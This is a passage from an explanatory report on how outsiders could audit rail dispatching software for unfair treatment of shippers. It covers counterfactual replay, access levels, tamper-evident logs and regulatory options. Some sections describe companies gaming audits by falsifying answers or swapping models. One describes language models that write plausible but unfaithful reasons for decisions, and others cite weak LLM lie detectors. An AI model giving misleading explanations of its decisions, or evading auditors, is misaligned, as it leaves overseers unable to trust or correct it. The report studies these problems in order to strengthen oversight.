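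The test works equally well on human dispatchers, who have no software to examine. According to Castagna and colleagues, most dispatching still relies on human expertise. But an outsider cannot tell from a count of waits whether a person or a planner made X's trains wait, or which fact about the trains mattered.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor inside the railroad can ask for several things, and they are useful for different purposes.

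| Access | In a dispatching case | What the auditor can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Give the planner a situation and receive a plan | Change one fact at a time and compare plans | Whether the planner gives the same answers in service |
| Logs | Saved inputs, plans and overrides | Check what happened on a given night | Alternatives that nobody saved |
| Settings and internal values | Priority weights and penalties, or a learned policy's trained values | Read an optimiser's priorities, or probe how a policy works | Whether the priorities are justified |
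| Code | The formula, the hard constraints and any rules applied before or after the calculation | Find hidden preferences and the component that caused a result | The settings and inputs on the night |
| Training data, reward and documents | The practice cases, the score the policy learned to raise, and design decisions | Trace a habit to its source and to whoever approved it | What the finished policy does |

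*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access "black-box" when auditors can only send queries and see the answers. White-box access lets them inspect the model itself. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data and documents that concern how a company built and used the system. The paper argues that a serious audit needs more than queries, and that auditors should always report what access they had because readers need this to interpret the results.

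*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system. They can repeat queries easily, use them on any kind of software, and find out how a system would behave before it harms anyone. The argument is good when a railroad wants to introduce a new planner. For a complaint about last year's trains, logs are a better minimum, because querying the current version may reveal little about the version that made the decision, and even the old version would need the old inputs.

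Source code reveals less than outsiders tend to expect, because a supplier may sell the same program to several railroads, each with its own weights, thresholds and list of required departure times. An auditor who read every line might learn that the program multiplies weights by minutes and still not know whose freight it delays. The code becomes important when several components act in turn, as in the yard method that applies hand-written rules before and after its neural network. An auditor could not test those parts separately with queries alone.

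Railroads will object that access exposes trade secrets and other customers' contracts. Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit this risk that would suit a railroad fairly well. An auditor could develop tests on a mock-up with invented trains, then send them to the railroad to run on the real system. For closer inspection, the auditor could work at the railroad's offices under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, so on-site inspection is possible even where the information is extremely sensitive.

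### Replaying a decision with one fact changed

The most direct test of whether a customer's identity affects the plan is a counterfactual replay, a rerun of the software with one recorded fact changed. For customer X, the work would go as follows:

1. Find the first plan that put X's train in the siding, because in later ones the train is already there.
2. Load the inputs saved with that plan into the version of the software that made it, with the same weights, time limit and other settings.
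3. Run the software with nothing changed, and check that it produces the plan in the log.
4. Replace X's name and customer number with another customer's, leave everything else alone, and run it again.
5. Restore X's identity and change a proxy, meaning a fact that could stand in for the customer, such as the service class or the terminal where the train started.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for a random sample of meets, including those where X's train did not wait.

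The other results mean little without the unchanged run in the third step. If that run gives a different plan from the one in the log, the auditor may have the wrong version of the program or incomplete inputs, or the program may make random choices. The run also helps check the railroad's honesty, because a program prepared specially for the auditor would have to reproduce decisions that the railroad had already logged.

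Many programs use random numbers to decide where to search first. The auditor can make those choices repeatable by fixing the "seed", the starting number from which the program generates the others. If the program has a time limit, the auditor can have it stop after a fixed number of steps instead, so that the computer's speed doesn't affect the result. If neither is possible, the auditor has to run each version of the case many times and compare how often the order changes.

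Suppose the auditor replays the 500 meets of X's trains and gets these invented results:

| What the auditor changes | Meets where a different train waits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| X's name and customer number | 5 |
| X's service class, from standard to premium | 85 |

Changing the name made no more difference than the program's randomness would. The service class clearly matters. In the earlier example, giving the grain train the intermodal train's weight would raise the penalty for holding it from 120 to 400, so the intermodal train would wait instead.

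A railroad could truthfully say that its planner ignores customers' names and still disadvantage X through X's class. Whether that is a problem depends on how X ended up in that class. If the premium class is listed in a public tariff and X chose the cheaper service, the 85 changes show that other customers got what they paid for. If a manager assigns the classes and refused X's request for premium service, the replay gives X a good estimate of how much the refusal harmed it.

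Some proxies cannot be changed on their own. If the auditor lengthens X's train in the data, the train may no longer fit the siding, and the order will change for a physical reason unrelated to favouritism. Some changes also create trains that could not exist, such as a coal train from a terminal that handles only containers. An optimiser will process such a train like any other, but a learned policy may behave oddly because its training data included no such train. The auditor should prefer changes that match trains the railroad runs.

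Replaying one plan is also much easier than replaying a whole night of dispatching. Once X's train goes first at one siding, it reaches the next one earlier, and the recorded positions of the other trains no longer apply. To find out how many minutes X would have saved over the whole trip, the auditor needs a simulator that moves every train forward from the changed decision. The result will be less certain because it depends on assumptions about how dispatchers, crews and later traffic would have responded.

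The inputs can be in a format that different suppliers' software can read. Kloster and colleagues published their dispatching problems in a common format so that rival programs could solve them. If a railroad saved its inputs in a similar format, an auditor could run a second planner on the same night's traffic. The auditor could then see whether a plan with less delay for X had been available, though not what the railroad's software had done.

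### Explaining an optimiser's choice

An optimiser puts a train in a siding because a hard constraint ruled out the alternative, because the alternative scored worse on its objective, or because the program ran out of time to find something better. An auditor with the saved inputs can usually tell which reason applied.

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would change the plan. Suppose the railroad explains that X's train had to wait because the other train was 7,200 feet long and the siding only 6,000. The auditor changes the siding to 8,000 feet in a copy of the data and runs the planner again. If the other train now waits, the siding's length did decide the order. The auditor can then verify the real length, which is on the railroad's track charts and which anyone can measure on a satellite photograph. The same method would reveal a sales promise that somebody had entered as a required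 departure time.

If no constraint was decisive, the auditor makes the planner find the best plan with the opposite order. The difference in cost between the two plans is how much the railroad would have lost, under its settings, by making the other train wait. The comparison has to cover the whole area because each choice can also delay trains further along. Counting those delays may narrow or reverse a difference of 120 against 150 at one siding.

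The size of the difference matters too. Suppose the chosen plan for the whole area scores 2,000, where lower is better, and the best plan with the opposite order scores 2,050. If the planner may stop when it is within 10 percent of the best possible plan, as the German system may, it could have stopped at either one, so the railroad cannot claim that its priorities required X to wait. A single case like this is harmless, but if X loses most of the near-ties, the auditor should look at how the program chooses its starting point and the order in which it considers trains.

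These explanations are faithful in a strict sense, because the numbers in them are the ones the program used. A manager still has to justify the settings that produced those numbers.

### Explaining a learned policy

A learned policy has no list of constraints and costs to report, so researchers have to build explanations for it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Among methods for explaining a policy as a whole, it lists 54 works that use policies people can read directly and 34 that build readable models to imitate policies people can't read.

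A policy that people can read might be a decision tree, which is a series of questions such as whether the track ahead is clear and how many cars are waiting. An auditor can follow the questions to the decision, and the explanation is faithful because the tree is the policy. This would be the best choice for a railroad that expected to justify its decisions. However, a tree small enough to read may sort cars less well than a neural network, and a tree with 10,000 questions is hardly more readable than the network.

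A stand-in avoids that sacrifice, because the railroad keeps the neural network and the auditor reads a tree trained to copy it. But a good copy can still be wrong about the decisions in dispute. Suppose the tree matches the network on 97 percent of 10,000 yard moves and differs on the other 300. If only 200 of the moves involved X's cars, the tree could be wrong about all of them and still match the network 97 percent of the time. An auditor given a stand-in should ask how often it agrees with the network on the complainant's cars.

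Other methods change the inputs slightly and attribute the decision to the inputs that had the most effect. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations built from queries alone often fail to identify what caused the result, and that a company can manipulate them to make a harmful decision look innocent. Counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to be different for the decision to change, come closest to what a shipper wants to know, but Saulières notes that research on learned policies has relatively few of them.

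Starting with the policy's inputs can be more productive. In the railway simulations by Castagna and colleagues, the part that decides when a train may depart receives the number of trains, how full the network is, the time remaining and the likely conflicts with other trains. It cannot favour a customer by name because its inputs don't include customer names. It could still disadvantage a customer whose route crosses many others, since that customer's trains would keep appearing as potential conflicts.

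An auditor with access to the policy's internal values can test it further. Casper and colleagues describe such a test for a chatbot that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. If a separate program cannot work out the user's politics from the chatbot's internal values, that is good evidence that the chatbot will not adjust its answers to them. For a yard policy, the auditor would train a program to guess from those values whose cars the policy was sorting. It would be reassuring if the program failed, though a better one might succeed. If it succeeded, the auditor would know only that the values contained this information, and would need a replay to find out whether it affected the moves.

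Replay is therefore the most dependable test for both learned policies and optimisers. It can show whether X's cars would have left earlier under another customer's name, which is enough for most complaints, even though it does not explain how the policy works.

### When the company knows the test questions

Even when the railroad is honest, tests based on queries can find faults, but no finite number of them can prove that there are none. If an auditor tries 1,000 randomly chosen meets and finds no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. On a railroad with 5,000 meets a day, that would be about 15 errors a day, and they might all affect the same customer.

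A railroad that wants to hide something has a much easier task. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a company must falsify to pass an audit that compares two groups:

answers to falsify ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose a regulator gives a planner 1,000 test meets, half of them with X's trains, and permits a gap of 5 percentage points. If the true gap is 12 points, the railroad has to falsify only 35 answers, because (0.12 − 0.05) × 500 = 35. That is 3.5 percent of the total, so an auditor who looked through the answers would probably notice nothing strange.

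The auditor can catch some of this by including questions whose true answers it already knows. If the railroad can't tell which questions these are, 20 of them give about a 51 percent chance of exposing at least one false answer, and 100 give about 97 percent. Freight trains are an unusually good source of such questions because the trade association's sensors recorded which trains waited at particular meets, and the auditor can ask the planner about those same situations. The auditor would have to leave out nights when a dispatcher overrode the plan.

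Companies have tailored their behaviour to regulators' tests. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than they otherwise would have.

They propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions and using encryption to hide which answers the auditor reads. A cheating company would then have to falsify far more answers to be fairly sure of passing, and each false answer is another chance of getting caught. The method adds little computation. A railroad would have little reason to object to the number of questions, since its planner already makes new plans all day.

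But no test of this kind can guarantee what the railroad does afterwards, because a company can show the auditor a compliant model and then put a different one into service. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that asking more questions and permitting a smaller gap reduce the room for such a switch but do not eliminate it. That is a reason to keep the outside test running after an inside audit. If X's trains start to wait more often in the month after the auditor leaves, the association's sensors will show it.

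Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 for deeper access in general. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what deeper access adds and found that it depends on the audit question. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of each audited model the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how large the auditors were.

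In one experiment, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups in the decisions of 1,650 small models. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the auditing network was reasonably large. Seeing inside the models reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because an auditor who sees enough decisions can measure the gap without knowing how the model made them.

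In another experiment, auditors had to detect when a company had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Adding the model's raw score and then its internal values, which gave auditors full access, raised average performance only from 0.50 to about 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

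These were artificial models with five inputs each, so the figures will not carry over to a movement planner, but the pattern still offers a basis for negotiating what a railroad discloses. If the dispute is about whether X's trains wait more often, a railroad that wants to keep its code secret could offer more logged decisions instead. Going from 500 to 2,000 meets per group would cut the margin of error from 6 points to 3. But more answers of the same kind are a poor substitute for access to the system that produced them when the dispute is about whether the railroad's answers are genuine.

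### Reasons written by a language model

Freight railroads do not appear to be using language models to dispatch trains. CSX has an AI assistant, but it answers customers' questions about shipments. According to Microsoft, whose software the assistant uses, more than 1,000 customers consulted it in its first 45 days. *PortAgent* (2025) proposes a language-model agent to dispatch vehicles in port terminals. The Princeton Consultants survey of rail managers found that generative AI, which includes language models, was more widely adopted than other kinds of AI in spring 2025. A railroad is therefore likely to try a language model somewhere in dispatching, if only to write the reasons for decisions that other software makes.

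*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how that can go wrong, although its designers meant the system to help. A learned policy drives a simulated taxi. When the taxi seems to contradict the passenger's request, a separate language model writes an explanation. It receives a summary of the surroundings and an instruction to pick the most safety-relevant factor nearby, such as a red light or a pedestrian, and explain it in a friendly, reassuring tone.

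The explanation may well be true, since the light may be red. But the language model has no access to the policy's internal calculation, so it is guessing. If the policy had braked because of a quirk in its training, the passenger would still hear about the red light. A railroad using the same design could tell X that its train waited because of heavy traffic ahead. There is nearly always some traffic ahead, so X could neither disprove the reason nor learn anything from it.

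Letting the language model make the decision itself would not solve the problem because its explanation may leave out what influenced the decision, as Turpin and colleagues found. The survey *Exploring the Roles of Large Language Models in Reshaping Transportation Systems* (2025) reports that explanations in traffic control sometimes lacked logical consistency. A reader can spot that failure, so it is less dangerous than a consistent explanation that leaves out the real cause and looks just like a good one.

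Looking inside the model is only of limited help. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when large language models were lying because they had been told to. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but averaged only 0.67 on kinds they had not seen in training. A misleading reason for a dispatching decision would be even harder to detect, since the model might just have produced a plausible sentence without lying in any sense that a detector could learn.

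An auditor should test a written reason by replaying the decision. If the reason given for holding X's train is the crew's legal hours, the auditor gives the crew four more hours in a copy of the data and runs the dispatching software again. If the train then goes first, the result supports the reason. If it still waits, the crew's hours did not decide the order on their own. The delay may have had two sufficient causes, such as a crew short of legal hours and a low priority class, so the auditor should also change both together before calling the explanation false.

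This works only if the railroad can run the same model again. Many companies use language models that a supplier hosts and replaces from time to time, and a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If the supplier has discarded the old version, the written reason might be the only evidence left, and nobody could check it.

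## Choosing oversight that outsiders can rely on

An auditor can replay a dispatching decision only if the railroad has saved the inputs and lets someone run the software. The federal record-keeping rule for dispatchers requires neither. Regulators check most railroad equipment closely for safety, but they have done little such checking of dispatching software.

### The gap in safety oversight

The FRA's standards for computer-based signal and train control products are in subpart H of 49 CFR part 236. To introduce such a product, a railroad must analyse its hazards, write a safety plan and show that the product will not make the line more dangerous. Section 236.911, as given in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.236.911 Exclusions*, exempts "office systems" from those standards. The term covers centralized computer-aided dispatching systems and traffic control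 boards. The exemption applies to existing systems and to later installations of the same technology.

Despite the exemption, part of a dispatching system must still meet the standards if it performs safety-critical functions within a new train control system or affects how safely that system works. A modification to an exempt system loses the exemption if it makes the system less safe or materially adds to its safety-critical functions. The FRA's older signal rules also continue to apply where relevant.

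Someone could argue that one of these limits covers a planner that sets routes without a dispatcher. A railroad would answer that the planner only chooses the order of trains, because separate signalling equipment prevents conflicting routes.

The FRA seems to read its powers narrowly. According to TTD's *Transportation Labor Urges Congress to Require Federal Oversight of Train Dispatching Software*, the dispatchers' union told the agency in March 2024 about a defect in BNSF's automated dispatching technology. When the feature was on, the system misrepresented train routes to the dispatcher. The FRA investigated and confirmed the problem, but wrote that there were "no supporting regulations providing oversight to dispatch systems".

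TTD is the transportation department of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, and it quotes only part of the FRA's letter. Its account is still useful to shippers as a rare public sign that BNSF automates some of its dispatching. TTD also lists more recent failures that dispatchers reported:

- In July 2025, an outage across Canadian National's 6,400-mile US network left dispatchers unable to track trains in 16 states.
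- In August 2025, an error at Norfolk Southern let an unauthorised employee remove safety protections while maintenance crews were working on active track.
- In November 2025, an outage affected about 94 percent of BNSF's network, in 28 states.
- In January 2026, Norfolk Southern's dispatchers had to remove every safety block and speed restriction for a system update, then re-enter them by hand.
- In May 2026, a system at an unnamed Class I railroad wrongly set a route for a northbound train and took away the signal of an oncoming southbound one, which stopped in time.

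The unions want regulation, and their list of failures leaves out the railroads' explanations. It also has no count from earlier years, so it cannot show whether such failures are becoming more common. It does show that a dispatching system can be down for most of a network at once. A decision log stored only inside that system could have a gap during an outage, so the railroad should keep a copy elsewhere.

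### The Safe Tracks Act and dispatcher certification

The *Safe Tracks Act* (2026), H.R. 8410, would end the exemption. Its one operative sentence would give the Secretary of Transportation 30 days to amend § 236.911 so that subpart H covers existing and future dispatching systems. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the bill on April 21, 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In June, TTD was urging Congress to pass it. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

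The bill sets a deadline for changing the rule but none for railroads to comply. The FRA would have to decide how a railroad should prove that a system already in use for years is safe, and what dispatchers should use if the proof is inadequate.

The FRA has proposed to repeal its 2024 rule on certifying dispatchers. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* reports opposition from some legislators. A repeal would remove a federal standard for the people who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, and the software would remain exempt. Railroads would presumably keep training dispatchers, as they did before the rule existed.

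Railroads generally want less regulation. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, rail executives called for embracing new technologies and moving away from heavy-handed rules, according to Progressive Railroading's *Senate panel hears ideas for modernizing the U.S. rail system*. The FRA is moving in that direction. In September 2025, its deputy administrator, Drew Feeley, said the agency had to remove ten regulations for every new one (Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025)). The agency already had 57 deregulatory efforts under way that June. A new FRA rule on dispatching software is therefore unlikely unless Congress requires one.

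The best argument against prior approval is that software needs frequent repairs, and a slow review could leave a known defect in service. Railroads can also point to changes that went well without prior approval. Stephens (2025), in *Union Pacific*, reports that the railroad moved its dispatching onto a new computer platform in phases over 17 months, and that its chief information officer said the wider changeover did not affect operations or customers. The FRA could avoid delaying urgent repairs by letting railroads install them immediately and report them afterwards.

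### Safe dispatching can still be unfair

Safety approval would not show whether a railroad had treated a customer fairly. A planner could pass every test in subpart H and still hold the same grain train every night, because a train standing in a siding is in no danger. If a manager cut the weight the planner gives the grain train from 3 to 2, the risk of a collision would stay the same and the FRA would have no reason to object.

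Software can also do a lot of commercial damage without causing an accident. Stephens reports that when CPKC extended its computer system to former Kansas City Southern lines in May 2025, customers in Louisiana, Mississippi and east Texas had nearly three months of congestion and delays.

The safety files might still help a fairness auditor, since they would record software versions and tests. But the FRA would hold them for its own purposes, and shippers would have no automatic right to see them. Fairness needs separate measures, most of which would have to come from the STB.

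| Measure | Obstacle it addresses | Legal authority | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logs, kept for three years | Missing records | STB, under § 11144 | $6,000 to $600,000 a year for storage, plus programming |
| Priority settings filed with the regulator | Secret settings, and settings that change | STB, under § 11145 | Little for the railroad; staff time at the STB |
| Tamper-evident records | Doubt about whether a record is genuine | STB, under § 11144 | Very little |
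| Confidential expert review | Secrecy | STB or a court, within a case | $40,000 for 100 hours at $400 an hour |
| Independent monitor | Decisions that are hard to explain, and patterns that no single shipper can see | A settlement or merger condition; otherwise probably a new law | $1.5 million a year for six people at $250,000 each |
| Merger conditions | Any of the above, at the merging railroads | STB, under § 11324 | Depends on the condition |

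The costs are rough estimates. The lower storage figure assumes one megabyte per plan and $25 per terabyte a month, and the higher one assumes plans a hundred times as large.

Section 11144 lets the STB prescribe the form of records about the movement of traffic, inspect and copy a railroad's records, and decide how long railroads must keep operating records. Section 11145 lets it demand periodic and special reports. A court struck down the STB's switching rule because the board had skipped a finding the statute required. A rule about records would be easier to defend, since Congress explicitly gave the board that power.

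### How securities regulators trace automated orders

Securities regulators have more experience with software that makes decisions faster than anyone can watch. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading played a large part. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full reconstruction, partly because no single record covered all the markets. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges to create such a record, now called the Consolidated Audit Trail.

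Brokers and exchanges report each step in handling an order: when a firm received it, changed it, sent it elsewhere, cancelled it or carried it out. The reports are due by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. Identifiers link the steps across firms, and the firms synchronise their clocks so that regulators can put the steps in sequence. A regulator can therefore reconstruct what happened before asking any broker for an explanation. European rules usefully add a requirement to identify the person or algorithm responsible for a trading decision, and regulators there can ask a firm for the parameters and limits of its trading algorithms.

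Most of this would suit railroads. Every freight car already has a number that connecting railroads recognise, and that number could link log entries across companies. Union Pacific deleted evidence about the Sunset Limited after 99 hours, and next-day reporting would have preserved it.

But the audit trail shows what an algorithm did, not why, and only regulators can use it. An investor who suspects unfair treatment cannot look up the order. The project was also slow, and brokers did not start reporting until 2020. Running the system has cost around $200 million a year, several times the original estimate. However, it handles hundreds of billions of records on a busy day, compared with 17,280 plans for the large railroad in the earlier storage example, so its cost is a poor guide to what railroads would pay. Because a shared railroad database could also be delayed, the STB should first make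 each railroad save its own records in a common format, and consider a shared database later.

### Decision logs that are hard to avoid

Railroads could avoid a rule that applied only to "AI dispatching" by calling their planners something else. A rule based on the result would be safer. It would require the railroad to save a log entry whenever one train waits more than 30 minutes for another, whether a dispatcher, an optimiser or a learned policy chose the order.

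Union Pacific already monitors its network in a similar way. According to Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's *Safety Integration Plan* (2026), Union Pacific's dispatchers get an alert when a train blocks one of its targeted road crossings for more than ten minutes. At critical crossings in Houston, the railroad notifies emergency responders after 30 minutes. A system that can detect a blocked crossing can presumably also detect a train that has stopped for another train.

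A railroad could get around a 30-minute threshold by holding a train for 29 minutes at each of three sidings, so the rule should also cover any trip in which a train waits more than an hour in total. A railroad might instead avoid waits at meets by keeping the train in the yard until the line was clear. To prevent that, the log should include trains held in the yard after they were ready to leave and cars that missed their planned train.

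Three years is a sensible minimum for keeping the entries, since it is longer than the two-year limit on damages claims. Once a dispute begins, the railroad should keep them until it ends. If an entry is missing, the board could count that against the railroad, as it does when a demurrage invoice leaves out required details.

Logging would do less about one-word override reasons such as "traffic". The railroad's managers should have to review a random sample of reasons every month and report how many were too vague to use.

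### Filing the numbers

A log entry with a weight of 3 shows what the planner used, but not whether the railroad had disclosed that weight or changed it for one night. Each railroad could file its settings confidentially with the STB, along with the approver's job title and the date they took effect. The board could publish the ranking of train classes and keep the weights secret.

The filing has to include every setting that can change the order of trains. Otherwise a railroad could file a reasonable weight for grain and then undo its effect by giving grain trains extra slack or adding a hard constraint that favours another customer. For a learned policy, the railroad would file the reward used in training, a description of the training cases and the version of the finished model.

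The STB has never had more than 200 staff, so it could not study every change. A computer could do most of the checking by comparing the settings in each log entry with those on file for that date. Staff would look only at mismatches and unusually frequent changes. Filing would prevent a manager from quietly changing a weight after a complaint, though it would not prove that the weight was reasonable.

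The Surface Transportation Board has recently demanded similar detail about calculations. In *Union Pacific Corporation and Union Pacific Railroad Company—Control—Norfolk Southern Corporation* (2026), it ordered the merging railroads to index their workpapers, showing which other workpapers feed into each one and which published figures depend on it. In August it also told them to refile any filtered data in unfiltered form. An auditor needs the same kind of records to trace a priority weight from a sales promise to a train in a siding.

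### Making changes to the log visible

A railroad that controls its own log could edit an entry after a complaint. A hash function makes this detectable. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry would include the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody altered Monday's entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Correcting the stored fingerprint would change that entry's own fingerprint, which would then no longer match the one stored in the entry after it, and so on through the log.

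The railroad could still rewrite the entire log from Monday onwards. To prevent this, it would send the day's last fingerprint to the STB every night. A fingerprint reveals nothing about customers or weights, and three years of them would fit on about 25 printed pages. Securities rules similarly require brokers to keep their electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or in a system that keeps a time-stamped history of every change.

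Fingerprints cannot show that an entry was true when the railroad wrote it, or that the railroad wrote an entry for every wait. To look for waits the railroad did not log, an auditor would need outside evidence, such as data from the sensors on shippers' cars.

### Who looks at the secret parts

Fingerprints and filings are useful only if somebody independent eventually reads the records. In a formal case, the STB can already let outside lawyers and experts see confidential material under a protective order. In the current Union Pacific–Norfolk Southern merger case, for example, the judge who handles evidence disputes set rules in June 2026 on who may see such material and what they must do first, according to Progressive Railroading's *UP-NS merger discovery process kicks off with establishment of guidelines* (2026).

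The usual ways to frustrate this kind of review are to mark all the evidence confidential and to produce it late. In the Sunset Limited case, the public could read very little of the evidence. But the board reserves the right to disclose confidential information in its decisions, and it did so in its May decision on the merger because it could not otherwise explain its findings properly. For dispatching disputes, the board could require every reviewer to publish a short finding on what decided the order, without customers' names or exact weights.

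Cost is a bigger problem for small shippers. A grain elevator that lost $30,000 will not spend $40,000 on an expert. Several shippers could split the cost of one, or the STB could appoint a neutral reviewer and charge the railroad if the complaint succeeded.

An independent monitor would spread the cost further by working for all of a railroad's customers. The monitor could replay a random sample of decisions every month and test new software before the railroad relied on it. An independent monitor is also the best option for learned policies, because repeated tests can reveal a bias that nobody can find by reading the model.

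The monitor could come to depend on the railroad. A railroad that chooses the monitor, pays it and decides what it may examine can get a favourable report without falsifying anything. The STB should appoint the monitor for a term long enough that it need not worry about renewal, and the monitor should be able to publish without the railroad's consent. It should also test without notice, so that the railroad cannot switch to different settings for the visit.

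The STB's own employees can inspect a railroad's records, but the board probably could not put a private monitor inside every railroad without new legislation. A merger gives the board more leverage over the railroads involved.

### Conditions on the Union Pacific–Norfolk Southern merger

The Surface Transportation Board (STB) rejected the first merger application as incomplete in January 2026. It accepted a revised one in May, paused the case to get more information, and restarted it on August 18. In September the board unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss the application without a review, according to Union Pacific (2026). Requests for conditions are due on November 18 and replies on February 16, 2027 (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger*, 2026). Final briefs are due on May 28, 2027, and the decision is due within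 90 days after the record closes (Rocker, *Timeline Set for UP-NS Merger Decision*, 2026). Railfan & Railroad's *STB Sets Timeline For Merger Review* puts the earliest decision in the second half of 2027.

A shipper that wanted to be a party of record, and so receive copies of every filing, had to give notice by September 4. A shipper that missed the November 18 deadline could either ask the board to accept a late request or work with a party that had met the deadline. The board plans a public hearing before the final briefs.

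According to the merger papers, Norfolk Southern's dispatching system, UTCS, includes Wabtec's Movement Planner, which helps to optimise the network and routes trains automatically. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern add that it can operate switches on pre-programmed routes. The Crescent settlement's requirement for a supervisor's approval thus applies to a railroad whose software can set a route by itself.

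At first, dispatchers in Omaha and Atlanta would keep their separate systems. The merged railroad would then evaluate both and probably choose one. The plan for combining them includes testing, training and a review of differences in dispatching rules, but no method for combining the two sets of priorities. If grain has a weight of 3 on one railroad and 5 on the other, some customers' trains will start waiting more or less often whichever weight the merged railroad keeps, perhaps without anyone telling those customers.

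The American Train Dispatchers Association (2025) opposed the merger when the railroads first applied, noting that the application projected 33 fewer dispatching jobs within three years. That is about 5 percent of the 630 dispatchers the railroads now employ. In the same statement, the union's president linked the cuts to larger territories and "unregulated technologies". The union has since reached a preliminary agreement with Union Pacific on preserving jobs, but larger territories would still leave each dispatcher less time to question the software's plans.

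In May the STB questioned the railroads' claim that their lines could carry more freight without harming passenger service. The railroads had supported the claim with a worksheet of how many trains each line could hold in a day. The board objected that the worksheet did not show how passenger and freight trains would interact, and suggested that the railroads supply a dispatching plan, among other evidence.

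The Surface Transportation Board also asked how the railroads would enforce "non-discriminatory handling" of traffic under Committed Gateway Pricing, a proposed programme that would offer merger-related rates to some customers on rival railroads. The question matters because a fair price does little for a customer whose cars keep missing the train. The railroads have also offered to arbitrate disputes over poor service caused by the merger. The board asked them to define "substantial deterioration in service" and explain what would happen to contract and exempt traffic, which the offer leaves out.

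The railroads filed their answers in July, along with customer protections covering pricing, service and oversight. Union Pacific (2026) says these protections go beyond those in any earlier rail merger. A customer should check whether any of them would let an outsider see why a particular train waited.

A useful condition would require the merged railroad to record every long wait by another company's train and compare those waits each month with waits by its own trains. A promise of equal treatment would not be enough. BNSF has had that promise for its trains on Union Pacific's lines since the 1996 merger, but in 2026 the STB called BNSF's complaint vague because the company brought so little evidence.

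The board could also require the railroads to file both sets of priority settings before combining them, and to tell customers whose class is about to change. When the merged railroad retires one of the dispatching systems, it should have to keep a working copy and the old records for three years, because nobody could replay that system's decisions without them.

The merged railroad could wait for the conditions to expire and then change its priorities. The arbitration offer, for example, would end three years after approval takes effect, which is also how long the railroads expect integration to take. A condition on dispatching should run for several years after the merged railroad starts using a single system.

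### Does the EU AI Act cover rail dispatching?

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties, including automatic logging and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not rail.

The Act may also classify AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that is covered by EU rail law and needs an outside safety assessment. Even then, the Act's main high-risk duties do not apply directly. EU lawmakers must instead take those duties into account when they write future rail rules. A planner that only chooses the order of trains, while separate equipment prevents collisions, may not be a safety component.

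The Act was originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a supplier should check which dates are now in force. The dates matter less for rail dispatching than the future rail rules do. Even where the Act applies in full, it generally requires users to keep logs for only six months, which would be too short for a shipper who has two years to sue.

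Existing EU rail law is more useful. It requires track operators to manage traffic transparently and without discrimination, and lets a train company appeal to the national rail regulator if it thinks the operator has treated it unfairly. That right applies whether a person or a program decided the order of the trains. American shippers have no appeal as direct.

### A specimen log entry

The entry below describes the grain train that waited 40 minutes for an intermodal train. The details are invented. The grain shipper can see some fields, but others are open only to a reviewer who has promised confidentiality.

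| Field | Entry | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Train that waited | Grain train, October 14, 2026, 1:10 to 1:50 a.m. | Shipper |
| Train that went first | Intermodal train, passed at 1:47 a.m. | Shipper, without customers' names |
| Lengths | Grain 5,600 feet; intermodal 5,900 feet; siding 6,400 feet | Shipper |
| First plan that required the wait | 12:57:40 a.m. | Shipper |
| Hard constraint that forced the order | None | Shipper |
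| Delay under each order | Grain waits: 40 minutes. Intermodal waits: 15 minutes | Shipper |
| Would equal weights reverse the order? | Yes | Shipper |
| Priority weights | Grain 3; intermodal 10 | Reviewer |
| Score of the plan for the whole area | Chosen plan 2,000; best plan with the order reversed 2,030; permitted margin 10 percent | Reviewer |
| Settings in force | Version 41, since September 1, 2026; approved by the vice president of network planning | Shipper sees the date and job title |
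| How the plan took effect | Automatically, after 20 seconds on the dispatcher's screen; the dispatcher could have stopped it | Shipper |
| Override and reason | None | Shipper |
| Software version and saved inputs | Planner 7.2; inputs saved | Reviewer |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | Matches | Reviewer |
| Keep until | October 14, 2029, or the end of any dispute | Shipper |

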